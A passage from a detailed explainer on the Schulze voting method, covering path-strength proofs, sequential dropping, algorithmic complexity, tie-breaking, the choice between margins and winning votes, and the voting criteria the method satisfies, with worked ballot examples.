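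Such a division always exists when the claim is true and s is the strength of the strongest path from a to b. The first group contains b and every candidate that b can reach through links of strength s or more. Candidate a is not in this group, because P[b,a] is less than s. No link from this group to the rest has strength s or more, because the candidate at its end would then belong to the group.

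If the pairwise table for the 21-ballot election is correct, one path and one division, with six numbers between them, are enough to confirm that d won. The path runs from d to b to a to c through links of 19, 13 and 14, so d reaches every other candidate with strength at least 13. The division puts a, b and c in the first group and d in the second. The links into d have 10, 2 and 12 supporters, so every path to d has strength at most 12.

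The surprising ranking of a above b is just as easy to check. The path from a through c to b has strength 14. With b alone in the first group, its links to the other candidates have 13, 6 and 2 supporters, so no path from b to a can be stronger than 13.

### Dropping the weakest majorities

A second procedure finds the same winners without calculating any path strengths. It is the "Schwartz sequential dropping" that Debian's committee recommended, and it works as follows:

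1. Start with all the majorities, leaving out ties.
2. Strike out any candidate x if another candidate y has a chain of remaining majorities leading to x, but x has no chain leading back to y.
3. If no majorities remain between the candidates who are left, those candidates are the winners. Otherwise, drop the weakest of these majorities, along with any of equal strength, and return to step 2.

On the 21 ballots, step 2 strikes out nobody at first, because the long cycle connects all four candidates. The weakest majority, d over a with 11 votes, is removed first. The remaining majorities still connect c to d, d to b, b to a, and a back to c, so step 2 again strikes out nobody. The next weakest majority, c over d with 12 votes, is then removed. Now no majority leads to d, but d still reaches b, then a, then c. Step 2 strikes out a, b and c, and d wins.

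The two procedures agree because, once all majorities up to a given strength are removed, y has a path to x only if P[y,x] is greater than that strength. Step 2 strikes out x when y can reach x but x cannot reach y. In that case P[y,x] is greater than P[x,y], so y ranks above x. Conversely, if y ranks above x, the weakest link on the strongest path from x to y is removed before the weakest link on the strongest path from y to x. At that point x loses its last path to y, unless the procedure has already struck out x.

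Striking out a candidate does not break any chain between the remaining candidates, because no struck-out candidate has a chain to a remaining one. Suppose a struck-out candidate x had a chain to a remaining candidate z. Step 2 struck out x because some candidate y has a chain to x but x has none back to y. Then y also has a chain to z through x, and since z was not struck out, z must have a chain back to y. But this gives x a chain to y through z, which is a contradiction.

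This procedure suits a small election counted by hand. It may also be easier to explain at a meeting, since it drops the least decisive results until a candidate is unbeaten. But it identifies only the winners, so an organisation that also needs to know who came third has to calculate the path strengths or run the procedure again in another form.

### Running times

With n voters and m candidates, a straightforward tally checks every pair of candidates on every ballot, so it takes time proportional to nm². The Floyd–Warshall procedure then makes m(m − 1)(m − 2) comparisons, which is 720 for 10 candidates and 970,200 for 100. An ordinary computer handles either number in well under a second. The procedure's running time grows with m³, so it takes about eight times as long when the number of candidates doubles.

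Checking whether one candidate is a winner takes only about m² steps. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the strongest paths from that candidate to everyone else by repeatedly extending the strongest path found so far. A second run with the links reversed finds the strongest paths back. Schulze suggests first testing the candidate whose worst defeat is the weakest, since that candidate is almost always the winner in random simulations. On the 21 ballots, the candidate to test first is d, whose only defeat is the 12 to 9 loss to c.

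*Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method*, by Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, turns the dropping procedure into an algorithm that finds the winner without calculating every path, which is faster when there are many candidates. The algorithm deletes links from the weakest up and keeps track of a group of candidates who can all still reach one another. When deleting the link from u to v splits the group, v can still reach u but u can no longer reach v, so the search continues in the part containing v. A specialised data structure keeps the groups up to date, and the expected running time is O(m² log⁴ m) for m candidates.

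In *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect*, Arora, Eppstein and Huynh (2026) reduced this to O(m² log m) with a simpler method. Their algorithm picks a candidate at random and runs Dijkstra's algorithm in both directions to find who ranks above that candidate. It then picks at random from those candidates and repeats the process until nobody ranks above the latest pick. On the 21 ballots, picking c first would leave a and d, and picking a next would leave d. The average number of rounds is roughly the natural logarithm of m, or about seven for 1,000 candidates.

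Each round has to use every candidate's links, including those of candidates already out of contention. In a four-candidate example from Arora and colleagues, the winner ranks above the runner-up only because of a path through the candidate who comes last. Leaving that candidate out of the later rounds would elect the runner-up.

| Task, given the pairwise counts | Method | Running time |
|---|---|---|
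| Full ranking | Floyd–Warshall | m³ |
| Full ranking | Fast matrix multiplication | about m^2.69 |
| Testing one candidate | Dijkstra, run twice | m² |
| All winners | Sornat and colleagues | m² log⁴ m, expected |
| One winner, and whether there are others | Arora and colleagues | m² log m, expected |

These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how running time grows more than actual speed. If the constants were equal and the logarithms in base 2, m² log⁴ m would fall below m³ only with more than 65,536 candidates. The single logarithm in the newer method adds much less to the running time. An organisation choosing among 20 candidates still gains nothing from either method, and Floyd–Warshall also gives the full ranking.

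The pairwise table has about m² entries, so any method that reads the whole table takes at least about m² steps. For large elections, producing the table from the ballots is the slower step. Sornat and colleagues link this step to the Dominance Product problem, which is to count, for every i and j, the values of k that satisfy A[i,k] ≤ B[k,j], where A and B are square tables of numbers. If k stands for a voter and the entries are positions on that voter's ballot, this amounts to counting the voters who rank candidate i above candidate j.

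They also show that finding a winner directly from the ballots would not avoid the difficulty. With about as many voters as candidates, it is at least as hard as Dominating Pairs, the problem of deciding whether some i and j satisfy the inequality for every k. For 30 years nobody had solved that problem in substantially fewer than r^2.5 steps for tables with r rows, and researchers generally assume that nobody can. If this is true, finding a winner from the ballots of m voters takes roughly m^2.5 steps, however quickly the last stage runs.

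Lower bounds of this kind are only as reliable as their assumptions, and two of the best-known assumptions were refuted in October 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which was hypothesized to take about n³ steps, and an O(n^1.9992) algorithm for finding three numbers that sum to zero, which was hypothesized to take about n² steps.

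The lower bound for the Schulze method depends on a different hypothesis, about Dominating Pairs, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams do not list as refuted in their abstract. But the evidence for the exponent 2.5 is of the same kind as the evidence for the two refuted hypotheses, namely decades without a better algorithm. The same paper also improves on a long-standing algorithm for shortest paths in unweighted directed networks. That algorithm's exponent would have been 2.5 even with the fastest conceivable matrix multiplication. The bound for Schulze elections therefore still stands, but there is less reason to be confident in it than before.

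The new shortest-path algorithm does not make the Schulze calculation faster. Floyd–Warshall can find both shortest paths and the strongest paths that the Schulze method uses, but strongest paths were already easier to compute. In 2009, Ran Duan and Seth Pettie found an algorithm for them with a running time well below m³.

### When two candidates win

The method can leave more than one winner. Suppose five voters rank three candidates, two of them abc, two bca and one cab. Then a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2. The strongest paths are:

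| | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| from a | – | 3 | 3 |
| from b | 3 | – | 4 |
| from c | 3 | 3 | – |

Candidate b ranks above c by 4 to 3, while a is level with both. No candidate ranks above a or b, so both are winners. They tie because the weakest majorities, a over b and c over a, are equally strong, so the dropping procedure removes both and leaves only b over c. If a over b were slightly weaker, the procedure would drop it alone, leaving b over c and c over a, and b would win. If c over a were slightly weaker, a would win.

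The example also shows that a Schulze ranking need not be a weak order, since a ties with both b and c while b ranks above c. Sornat and colleagues describe the method's output as a weak order, which would rule this out, but Schulze correctly calls it a strict partial order.

Two candidates can both win only if at least two links are equally strong. To see why, suppose a and b both win and all the links have different strengths. Neither candidate ranks above the other, so P[a,b] equals P[b,a], and the strongest paths in the two directions must have the same weakest link, say from x to y. On the path from b to a, every link after y is stronger than this link, so P[y,a] is greater than its strength. P[a,y] cannot also be greater than its strength, because a stronger path from a to y could be joined to the rest of the path from y to b, making a path from a to b stronger than P[a,b]. So y ranks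 above a, which contradicts the assumption that a wins.

In large elections, two links rarely have the same strength. If voters chose their rankings at random, the typical pairwise margin would grow with the square root of the number of voters. The chance that two particular margins are equal would shrink by the same factor, so an electorate 100 times as large would have about a tenth of the chance. Schulze proves that, for any fixed number of candidates, the share of profiles without a unique winner approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Ties are still a concern for a committee of five, because its margins can take only a few values.

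Schulze proves that when candidates tie for the win, adding one suitable ballot can make any one of them the sole winner. He calls this property resolvability. In the example, adding an abc ballot makes a beat b by 4 to 2 and reduces c's victory over a to a 3 to 3 tie, so a wins alone. Adding a bca ballot instead makes b the sole winner.

### Breaking ties

An organisation with one seat to fill still has to choose between a and b. Schulze orders the equally strong links using ballots drawn at random. Links that match the preferences on the first ballot go above links that contradict them. If two links are still tied, the next ballot is used in the same way, and so on.

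With the five ballots, the draw decides which of two tied links, a over b or c over a, is weaker. An abc ballot agrees only with a over b, so c over a becomes the weaker link and a wins. A bca ballot agrees only with c over a, so b wins. The cab ballot agrees with both, so another ballot is drawn. Candidates a and b therefore have an even chance of winning. If the bylaws give the chair the deciding vote, the chair's ballot is used first. Schulze adds further steps for links that start or end at the same candidate, which matter when there are clones. If the ballots still leave anything undecided, he uses a random order of the candidates.

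Letting one random ballot decide every pair that the method leaves level would be simpler, but it can create a cycle. In the example, a cab ballot would put c above a and a above b, while the method has already put b above c. Arora and colleagues give a similar example with four ballots. They suggest instead adding a different, very small random amount to the strength of each link, so that all the strengths differ and there is one winner.

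Even when all the margins differ, some candidates below the winner can remain unranked relative to each other. Arora and colleagues prove that there is always a single candidate at the top and a single one at the bottom in this case, but any transitive pattern of ranked and unranked pairs can occur between them. Two candidates in the middle are unranked relative to each other when the strongest paths between them in both directions share the same weakest link.

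For these pairs, Schulze forbids the shared link and compares the strongest paths that avoid it. If they also share a weakest link, he forbids that link too, and continues until one candidate is ahead. In one of his examples, the paths between a and b both depend on the link from c to d. Without it, the strongest path from a to b is the direct link, which has 33 votes to 30, so a ranks above b. Because each pair has its own set of forbidden links, the original proof of transitivity no longer applies, so Schulze separately proves that the completed ranking has no cycles.

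## Measuring the strength of a majority when ballots are incomplete

With ties or truncated ballots, the order of the links depends on how we measure their strength. A Condorcet winner wins under every measure below, but in a cycle, the choice of measure can change who wins.

### Four measures

Schulze defines four ways to compare the links between candidates. Each uses only a link's support and its opposition:

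- **Margin:** support minus opposition.
- **Ratio:** support divided by opposition. If two links have no opposition, the one with more support is stronger, so 5 to 0 is stronger than 3 to 0.
- **Winning votes:** the victory with more support is stronger. If the support is equal, the victory with less opposition is stronger.
- **Losing votes:** the victory with less opposition is stronger. If the opposition is equal, the victory with more support is stronger.

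All four measures rank every victory above every tie and every tie above every defeat. Reversing two links also reverses their order, so the rules for ordering victories also determine the order of defeats.

On the 21 ballots from the first section, the measures agree:

| Majority | Votes | Margin | Ratio | Winning votes | Losing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d over b | 19 to 2 | 17 | 9.50 | 19 | 2 |
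| c over b | 15 to 6 | 9 | 2.50 | 15 | 6 |
| a over c | 14 to 7 | 7 | 2.00 | 14 | 7 |
| b over a | 13 to 8 | 5 | 1.63 | 13 | 8 |
| c over d | 12 to 9 | 3 | 1.33 | 12 | 9 |
| d over a | 11 to 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 11 | 10 |

The measures must rank links in the same order when every ballot is a full strict ranking, because support and opposition then add up to the number of voters, n. A link with W supporters has a margin of 2W − n and a ratio of W/(n − W). As W increases, both rise and the opposition falls.

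This argument fails when some pairs have more ties than others. Suppose that, among 100 voters, one majority is 60 to 40 and another is 20 to 5, with the other 75 voters expressing no preference. The first is stronger by margin (20 against 15) and by winning votes (60 against 20). The second is stronger by ratio (4 against 1.5) and by losing votes (5 against 40, where fewer is stronger). Such gaps are common when voters have compared some pairs of options far more often than others.

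### Twenty ballots and three winners

A much smaller election is enough to change the winner. Seven voters rank b first and c second, five list only c, and eight list only a. With bottom completion, the pairwise counts are:

| Majority | Support | Opposition | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| b over c | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| c over a | 7 + 5 = 12 | 8 | 0 |
| a over b | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The majorities form a cycle, and each candidate has exactly one defeat. The dropping procedure removes the weakest majority first, so the candidate that majority had defeated is unbeaten and wins.

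| Measure | b over c | c over a | a over b | Weakest majority | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 7 − 5 = 2 | 12 − 8 = 4 | 8 − 7 = 1 | a over b | b |
| Ratio | 7/5 = 1.40 | 12/8 = 1.50 | 8/7 = 1.14 | a over b | b |
| Winning votes | 7 | 12 | 8 | b over c | c |
| Losing votes | 5 | 8 | 7 | c over a | a |

Under losing votes, the largest number marks the weakest majority, because it counts the votes against the victory. The full rankings also differ. Margins and ratio give b, c, a; winning votes give c, a, b; and losing votes give a, b, c.

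The measures differ in how they treat the voters with no preference between two candidates. Each one orders the majorities as if those voters had taken sides in a particular way:

| Measure | Where the missing votes go | b against c | c against a | a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | half to each side | 11 to 9 | 12 to 8 | 10.5 to 9.5 |
| Ratio | in the same proportions as the other votes | 11.7 to 8.3 | 12 to 8 | 10.7 to 9.3 |
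| Winning votes | all to the losing side | 7 to 13 | 12 to 8 | 8 to 12 |
| Losing votes | all to the winning side | 15 to 5 | 12 to 8 | 13 to 7 |

In each row, the first number in each pair determines the order of the majorities. The completed counts are used only to measure strength, while the actual ballots determine who beats whom, so b still beats c under winning votes even though the table shows 7 to 13.

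### Woodall's plurality criterion

The result under margins looks odd from one angle. Eight voters put a first, while only seven list b at all, yet b wins.

The mathematician Douglas Woodall proposed a criterion that rules this out by requiring that b not win if more voters rank a first than list b anywhere on their ballots. In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, Woodall (1994) calls it a "rather weak property" and doubts that anyone would seriously consider a rule without it. Schulze's version also covers ballots with ties. It counts a as ranked first when a voter strictly prefers a to every other candidate, and b as listed when a voter strictly prefers b to at least one other candidate.

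The 20 ballots show that the Schulze method breaks the criterion with margins or ratio, but Schulze proves that it satisfies the criterion with winning votes or losing votes. The proof for winning votes compares the link from a to b with the links that leave b. Everyone who puts a first prefers a to b, so in the example the link from a to b has at least eight supporters. Any path from b back to a starts with a link from b, which has at most seven supporters because only seven voters prefer b to anyone. The path back is therefore weaker, and a ranks above b.

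The proof for losing votes uses the links that lead to a. Every voter who puts a first opposes these links, so each has at least eight opponents. The link from a to b has at most seven, so it is stronger than any path from b to a.

Woodall's *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules* (1996) gives a similar election with 30 voters, in which 11 rank a first and b second, 7 list only b, and 12 list only c. Here a beats b by 11 to 7, b beats c by 18 to 12, and c beats a by 12 to 11. The criterion excludes a because a appears on only 11 ballots, fewer than the 12 that rank c first. But a still wins under margins, because its only defeat is by one vote.

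In Woodall's view, how serious this is depends on what voters mean by a short ballot. If the 12 voters who list only c are indifferent between a and b, we can treat them as if half had voted cab and half cba, and electing a is not too bad. If they want c and definitely do not want the others, and the seven b voters reject a and c in the same way, then c clearly has more support than a. The instructions on the ballot paper may affect which reading is right.

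Woodall shows that a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies the criterion must sometimes make a winner lose when extra voters put that candidate first. In the 30-voter election, b wins under winning votes. If two more voters submit ba, candidate a beats b by 11 to 9 and c by 13 to 12, and becomes the Condorcet winner. Electing c in the original election would not avoid the problem, because five extra cb ballots would make b the Condorcet winner.

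### The case for margins

When the strength of a majority is measured by margins, two voters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out. Their ballots add one vote to each side of every pair on which they disagree, so the margins stay the same. Schulze calls this reversal cancellation.

Winning votes lack this property. Suppose two more people vote in the 20-ballot election. One ranks a and b equally, above c, and the other casts the exact reverse, with c above a and b. The majority for b over c grows from 7–5 to 8–6, while a over b stays at 8–7. The two majorities now have equal support, but a over b has more opposition, so it becomes the weakest. The winner under winning votes therefore changes from c to b.

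Another argument for margins is to imagine that the voters had to complete their ballots and tossed a coin for each missing comparison. The eight a voters would have to order b and c, and the five c voters would have to order a and b. That makes 13 coin tosses and 8,192 equally likely results. The Schulze winners are:

| Result | Completions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| b wins alone | 3,538 | 43.2% |
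| c wins alone | 2,500 | 30.5% |
| a wins alone | 37 | 0.5% |
| Two or more candidates tie | 2,117 | 25.8% |

All the completed ballots are full rankings, so the choice of measure no longer matters. The margin winner, b, does best, but is the only winner in fewer than half of the cases. The argument also assumes that a coin toss decides the missing preferences. If at least six of the eight a voters actually preferred c to b, c would beat both rivals on the completed ballots.

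Margins also measure how close a candidate is to being the Condorcet winner. In the 20-ballot election, b would need two extra ballots naming only b, c would need three naming only c, and a would need five naming only a. CIVS cites this closeness as an attraction of Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst defeat is weakest.

*"Winning votes" versus "margins"*, an article on a website that promotes score voting, includes a larger example by Juho Laatu that supports a similar point. A thousand voters rank only a and b, in that order, and another thousand rank only c and d, in that order. a beats b by 1,000 to 0, c beats d by the same score, and all the other comparisons are ties, so a and c seem to be the strongest candidates.

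If one more voter ranks d first and b second, d beats a and b by 1,001 to 1,000, and b beats c by the same count. Under winning votes, these three victories are stronger than c's victory over d, which has 1,000 supporters. The path from d through b to c is therefore stronger than the direct link from c to d, and d wins the election. Under margins, c's victory over d has a strength of 999 and the new victories have a strength of 1 each, so a and c still tie for first place. Electing d under margins would take about 500 such ballots.

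### The case for winning votes

When majorities form a cycle, a voting rule has to overrule at least one of them, and supporters of the winning-votes measure want to overrule as few people as possible. When Debian's developers rewrote their voting procedure, an early draft used the losing-votes measure, which treats a defeat as weaker the more votes the losing option has. Matthias Urlichs, in *Re: Request for comments*, objected that dropping a defeat throws away the votes of the people who supported it, so the rule should drop the defeat with the fewest supporters. *The Debian Voting System*, a guide to the project's method, gives the same reason.

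In the 20-ballot election, measuring strength by winning votes overrules the seven voters who prefer b to c, using margins overrules the eight who prefer a to b, and using losing votes overrules the 12 who prefer c to a. This is a strong argument against losing votes, because the 12 are the only majority that includes more than half the voters. The argument is weaker against margins, because overruling the seven who prefer b to c satisfies the five who prefer c to b, a net loss of two. Overruling the eight who prefer a to b satisfies the seven who prefer b to a, a net loss of only one.

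A more practical worry is that margins can reward voters for truncating their ballots. Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | abc |
| 20 | bac |
| 31 | cba |

If everyone submits a full ranking, b beats a by 51 to 49 and c by 69 to 31, so b is the Condorcet winner. If the 49 voters who prefer a to b list only a, they no longer support b against c, and c beats b by 31 to 20. Since b still beats a, and a still beats c by 69 to 31, there is a cycle. The margins are 2 for b over a, 11 for c over b and 38 for a over c, so under margins the weakest majority is b over a, and a wins. The 49 voters have elected their favourite by leaving out their second choice. Listing b would have made a lose, which is a failure of later-no-harm. Under winning votes, the weakest majority is c over b, with 31 supporters, and b still wins.

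This protection holds whenever b is the Condorcet winner on the full ballots and more than half of all voters prefer b to a. Under winning votes, the voters who prefer a to b then cannot elect a by truncating their ballots. Truncation can turn preferences into ties, but it never adds support to a link, so every link to b still has the support of less than half the voters. The link from b to a keeps its majority of all voters, so it is stronger than any path from a to b.

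Measuring majorities by winning votes prevents truncation from succeeding in this election, but it does not prevent voters from succeeding with a false order. If the 49 voters submit acb, c beats b by 80 to 20, a beats c by 69 to 31, and b beats a by 51 to 49. The majority for b over a is then the weakest under all four measures, and a wins. CIVS calls this tactic burying and describes truncation as a weaker form of it. Burying is riskier, however, because it can elect the candidate that the voters falsely ranked higher.

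Voters also have less need under winning votes than under margins to rank a compromise candidate above their favourite. *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* gives an example with 20 full rankings, with the candidates renamed x, y and z here. Nine voters submit xyz, six yzx and five zxy. x beats y by 14 to 6, y beats z by 15 to 5, and z beats x by 11 to 9, so x wins. The six yzx voters prefer z to x. If they rank z level with y at the top, y's victory over z shrinks to 9 to 5. Under winning votes, this is now the weakest majority, so z wins. Under margins, z's victory over x is still the weakest, with a margin of 2 compared with 4 for y over z, so x still wins. The six voters would have to rank z above y, their favourite, to elect z under margins.

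If a voter who ranked A above B instead ranks them equally, A's majority over B loses one supporting vote. If the voter reverses them, it also gains one opposing vote. The margin therefore falls by one with a tie and by two with a reversal, but winning votes fall by one in both cases, provided A still beats B.

Winning votes has a modest advantage over margins. *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* considers random three-candidate elections in which voters may tie two candidates. In elections with a cycle, the only tactic that works is demoting the favourite in 74% of cases under margins and 67% under winning votes. Only about one in 19 of the random elections has a cycle.

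Margins fit better if voters usually leave candidates out because they have no opinion, since splitting the missing votes equally is then a reasonable guess. Winning votes are safer if blanks usually mean rejection, or if a large faction is likely to truncate its ballots on purpose. Neither argument favours losing votes.

### Which measure organisations use

Debian's constitution uses winning votes. One defeat is weaker than another if fewer voters support it or, when support is equal, if more voters oppose it. Before any check for cycles, the procedure drops every option that does not defeat the default option, such as "None of the above", by the required majority. This makes it harder for an option that few voters list to win.

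LiquidFeedback, a program for discussing and voting on proposals online, also uses winning votes. *Search for a Tie-breaker* (Behrens, 2014), published in its developers' journal, gives a majority of 36 to 27 a strength of 36, not the margin of 9. All voters in that example submit full rankings, so margins would give the same result.

Schulze's paper does not settle on one measure, although it describes margin and ratio as the most intuitive. The election statute he proposes in the appendix uses margins. Its example is the 21-ballot election, in which d ranks above a by 5 to 3 when measured by margins, rather than by 13 to 12.

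On CIVS, the measure of strength depends on the voting rule. The default, a version of Minimax, compares defeats by margin and then by ratio. CIVS Ranked Pairs and MAM measure strength by winning votes, and accept majorities from the strongest down unless they conflict with stronger ones. On the 20 ballots, the default would therefore elect b, while Ranked Pairs and MAM would elect c. CIVS shows the results under all its rules, so an organiser who has not chosen one in advance could face a dispute over which candidate won.

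Software libraries differ too. The Schulze function in the Python library pref_voting uses margins by default. The Rust library tallystick recommends winning votes to users who are unsure.

| Rules or software | Measure |
|---|---|
| Debian | Winning votes |
| LiquidFeedback | Winning votes |
| Schulze's proposed statute | Margins |
| CIVS, default Minimax rule | Margins, then ratio |
| CIVS, Ranked Pairs and MAM | Winning votes |
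| pref_voting, default | Margins |
| tallystick, recommended | Winning votes |

The CIVS overview does not specify a measure for its Schulze option, and bylaws that require only "the Schulze method" do not specify one either. An organisation can test its software by entering the 20 ballots. If b wins, the program uses margins or ratio. If c wins, it uses winning votes, and if a wins, it uses losing votes.

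## What the method guarantees

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and it has several other properties that hold for every possible set of ballots. Some limit which candidates can win on a given set of ballots. Others limit how the result can change when voters revise their rankings or when a candidate joins or leaves the race.

The proofs compare paths, so some of them place a condition on how we order links by strength. One condition, which Schulze calls positive responsiveness, is that a link gets stronger when it gains support without gaining opposition, or loses opposition without losing support. The other is that victories are stronger than ties, and ties are stronger than defeats.

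| Property | Condition on the measure of strength |
|---|---|
| Condorcet winner, Condorcet loser and Smith set | Victories above ties above defeats |
| Stability when the best or worst candidate leaves | Victories above ties above defeats |
| Pareto and monotonicity | Positive responsiveness |
| Independence of clones, prudence and reversal symmetry | None |

The four measures in the previous section meet both conditions. Ordering the links by support alone would not, because a 10 to 20 defeat would then count as stronger than a 7 to 5 victory. A program that ordered links this way could make a Condorcet winner share the win with another candidate.

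### Candidates who beat everyone or lose to everyone

The Condorcet criterion requires a Condorcet winner to be the only winner. The Condorcet loser criterion requires that a candidate who loses to every other candidate not win. Both follow from the Smith criterion, which applies whenever the candidates can be divided into two groups so that everyone in the first beats everyone in the second. All the winners must then come from the first group, and everyone in it must rank above everyone in the second.

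The sole member of a one-member first group is the Condorcet winner, and the sole member of a one-member second group is the Condorcet loser. The smallest possible first group is the Smith set.

The Schulze method meets the criterion because it ranks every candidate a in the first group above every candidate b in the second. The direct link from a to b is a path made up of one victory. Any path from b to a must cross from the second group into the first, and that link is a defeat. Since victories are stronger than defeats, every path from b to a is weaker than the direct link from a to b.

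The criterion also protects a majority that agrees on a group of candidates but not on their order. If more than half of the voters rank every member of a group above everyone else, each member beats everyone outside the group, so a member of the group wins. A party supported by 55% of the voters can therefore run five candidates without losing the seat, as long as those voters rank all five above the rest.

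Candidates outside the Smith set cannot affect the result by standing. Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, call this independence of Smith-dominated alternatives. Any path between two members of the set that passes through an outsider includes a link where the outsider loses to a member. The direct link between the two members is at least a tie in one direction, so the stronger of their two paths never needs to pass through an outsider. In the 2021 Minneapolis race from the first section, the weakest majority in the cycle was Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab, so the Schulze method with margins would have elected Arab, with or without the two candidates outside the cycle.

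Ties can make the Smith set much larger. In February 2011, the Pirate Party in Berlin used the Schulze method to choose the top name on its list for the city's parliament, with seven candidates and 106 valid ballots. Magalski beat Baum, Baum beat Mayer, and Mayer beat Magalski. But Magalski only tied with Wittich, so the Smith set had to include Wittich, then Höfinghoff, who beat Wittich, and so on until it contained all seven candidates.

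Under the Schulze method, the winner still had to be Magalski, Baum or Mayer, and Magalski won. Chains of majorities led from these three to each of the other four, and no chain led back. Schulze shows that a candidate with such a one-way chain to another always ranks higher, which is the Schwartz criterion. Much as before, this is because the chain consists only of victories, while any path back contains at least one tie or defeat.

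### Unanimous preferences

The Schulze method satisfies the Pareto criterion: if every voter ranks a above b, then a ranks above b in the result, so b cannot win. The link from a to b is unanimous, and under positive responsiveness no link is stronger and only other unanimous links are as strong. So b could tie with a only if every link on some path from b to a were also unanimous. Every voter would then rank each candidate on that path above the next, and therefore b above a, but every voter ranks a above b.

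A rule can respect the Smith set and still elect an option that every voter ranks below another. Suppose three voters submit the rankings abcd, bcda and cdab. All three prefer c to d, yet a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, so d is in the Smith set. A chair who put the options to a vote in pairs could get d elected by starting with b against c, then putting the winner against a, and that winner against d. The Schulze method leaves a, b and c tied for the win and excludes d, because the path from c to d has strength 3 and the strongest path back has strength 2.

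A second version of the criterion covers voters who tie the two candidates. If no voter ranks b above a, then the method does not rank b above a, and b can win only if a wins too. The proof takes the strongest path from b to a and swaps its ends, making it a path from a to b. Everyone who prefers b to some third candidate also prefers a to that candidate, so the swap weakens no link.

This protection also covers decoy candidates. Suppose b would lose, and b's supporters nominate another candidate, e, whom no voter prefers to b. Schulze proves that b still loses. Any path from b that runs through e could go straight from b to the candidate after e without becoming weaker, so adding e doesn't strengthen any of b's paths to the other candidates.

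### Moving a candidate up

Monotonicity requires that a candidate is not hurt when some voters move that candidate up on their ballots and keep the other candidates in the same relative order. In particular, a candidate who was a winner before the change must still be a winner.

The proof for the Schulze method has four steps:

1. For every other candidate f, N[a,f] stays the same or rises, and N[f,a] stays the same or falls. The counts between the other candidates do not change.
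2. By positive responsiveness, no link from a gets weaker and no link to a gets stronger.
3. A path from a to b visits a only once, at the start. It therefore contains one link from a and none to a, so it cannot get weaker, and P[a,b] cannot fall.
4. A path from b to a contains one link to a and none from a. It cannot get stronger, so P[b,a] cannot rise.

So if a ranked above b, a still does, and if b did not rank above a, b still does not.

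If the four cdba voters among the 21 move d to the top and submit dcba, the link from c to d drops from 12 supporters to 8. The strongest path to d is now the direct link from a, with 10, while the paths from d still have strength at least 13. d now beats c by 13 to 8 and is the Condorcet winner.

Without monotonicity, a candidate could lose an election by persuading more voters. Holliday and Pacuit note that instant-runoff voting lacks this property because extra support for one candidate can change who is eliminated in an earlier round. Schulze also proves a stricter version for ties, in which moving one of the tied winners up either leaves the set of winners unchanged or shrinks it.

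The guarantee covers changes to existing ballots but not extra ballots that rank the winner first, because extra ballots also change the counts between the other candidates.

### Similar candidates

In 1969 the Canadian city now called Thunder Bay held a vote on its name. Opinion polls had shown that a majority preferred "The Lakehead" to "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". "Thunder Bay" won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for "Lakehead" and 8,377 for "The Lakehead". The two losing names together had 23,679 votes.

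Opponents can also split a vote on purpose. When José Javier Rodríguez defended his Florida Senate seat in 2020, his opponents arranged for a candidate called Alex Rodríguez to run against him. Alex Rodríguez took 2.96% of the vote, and the incumbent lost 48.51% to 48.53%. Near-copies are even easier to produce when the options are texts, since anyone can change a few words in a proposal and resubmit it.

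Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones in 1987 as a defence against such tactics. He knew them at first hand: Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) mention in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that Tideman once won a school election after nominating an opponent's best friend. A set of clones is a group of candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, with no outsider in between. If clones replace a single candidate, the criterion requires two things:

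- An outsider wins after the change exactly when that outsider won before it.
- At least one of the clones wins exactly when the original candidate won.

The Schulze method meets the criterion because each outsider has the same pairwise result against every clone as against the original candidate. If we replace the original candidate in a path with any one of the clones, the path keeps its strength. Conversely, if a path passes through several clones, we can replace everything from the first clone to the last with the original candidate. The remaining links are as strong as before, so the new path is at least as strong as the old one. The strongest paths between outsiders, and between outsiders and clones, therefore have the same strength as before cloning. The argument works for any measure of strength based on support and opposition.

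Fifteen ballots show the difference this makes. Candidates x, y and z are clones, and d is the only outsider:

| Number of ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | xyzd |
| 3 | yzxd |
| 3 | zxyd |
| 2 | dxyz |
| 2 | dyzx |
| 2 | dzxy |

Nine voters prefer all three clones to d, and six prefer d to all three, so each clone beats d by 9 to 6. The clones form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 10 to 5.

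Each clone's worst defeat is 10 to 5, while d's is only 9 to 6. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, so it elects d, even though d loses to every other candidate. If x had been the only clone, the nine voters who prefer the clones to d would have elected x by 9 to 6.

The Schulze method compares the strongest paths:

| | to x | to y | to z | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from x | – | 10 | 10 | 9 |
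| from y | 10 | – | 10 | 9 |
| from z | 10 | 10 | – | 9 |
| from d | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |

All three clones rank above d by 9 to 6, so d loses. The clones tie for the win because they are level with one another at 10, and a tie-breaker has to choose one of them.

The guarantee applies only if every single voter keeps the clones together. Pierczyński and Szufa (2024), in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, describe an election in which Alice and Adam belong to one party and Bob to another:

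| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46% | Adam, Alice, Bob |
| 5% | Alice, Bob, Adam |
| 43% | Bob, Alice, Adam |
| 6% | Bob, Adam, Alice |

Without Adam, Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49. With Adam in the race, Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46 and Adam beats Alice by 52 to 48, creating a cycle. Alice's majority over Bob is the weakest of the three, so the Schulze method elects Bob. Alice and Adam would be clones if the 5% had not put Bob between them.

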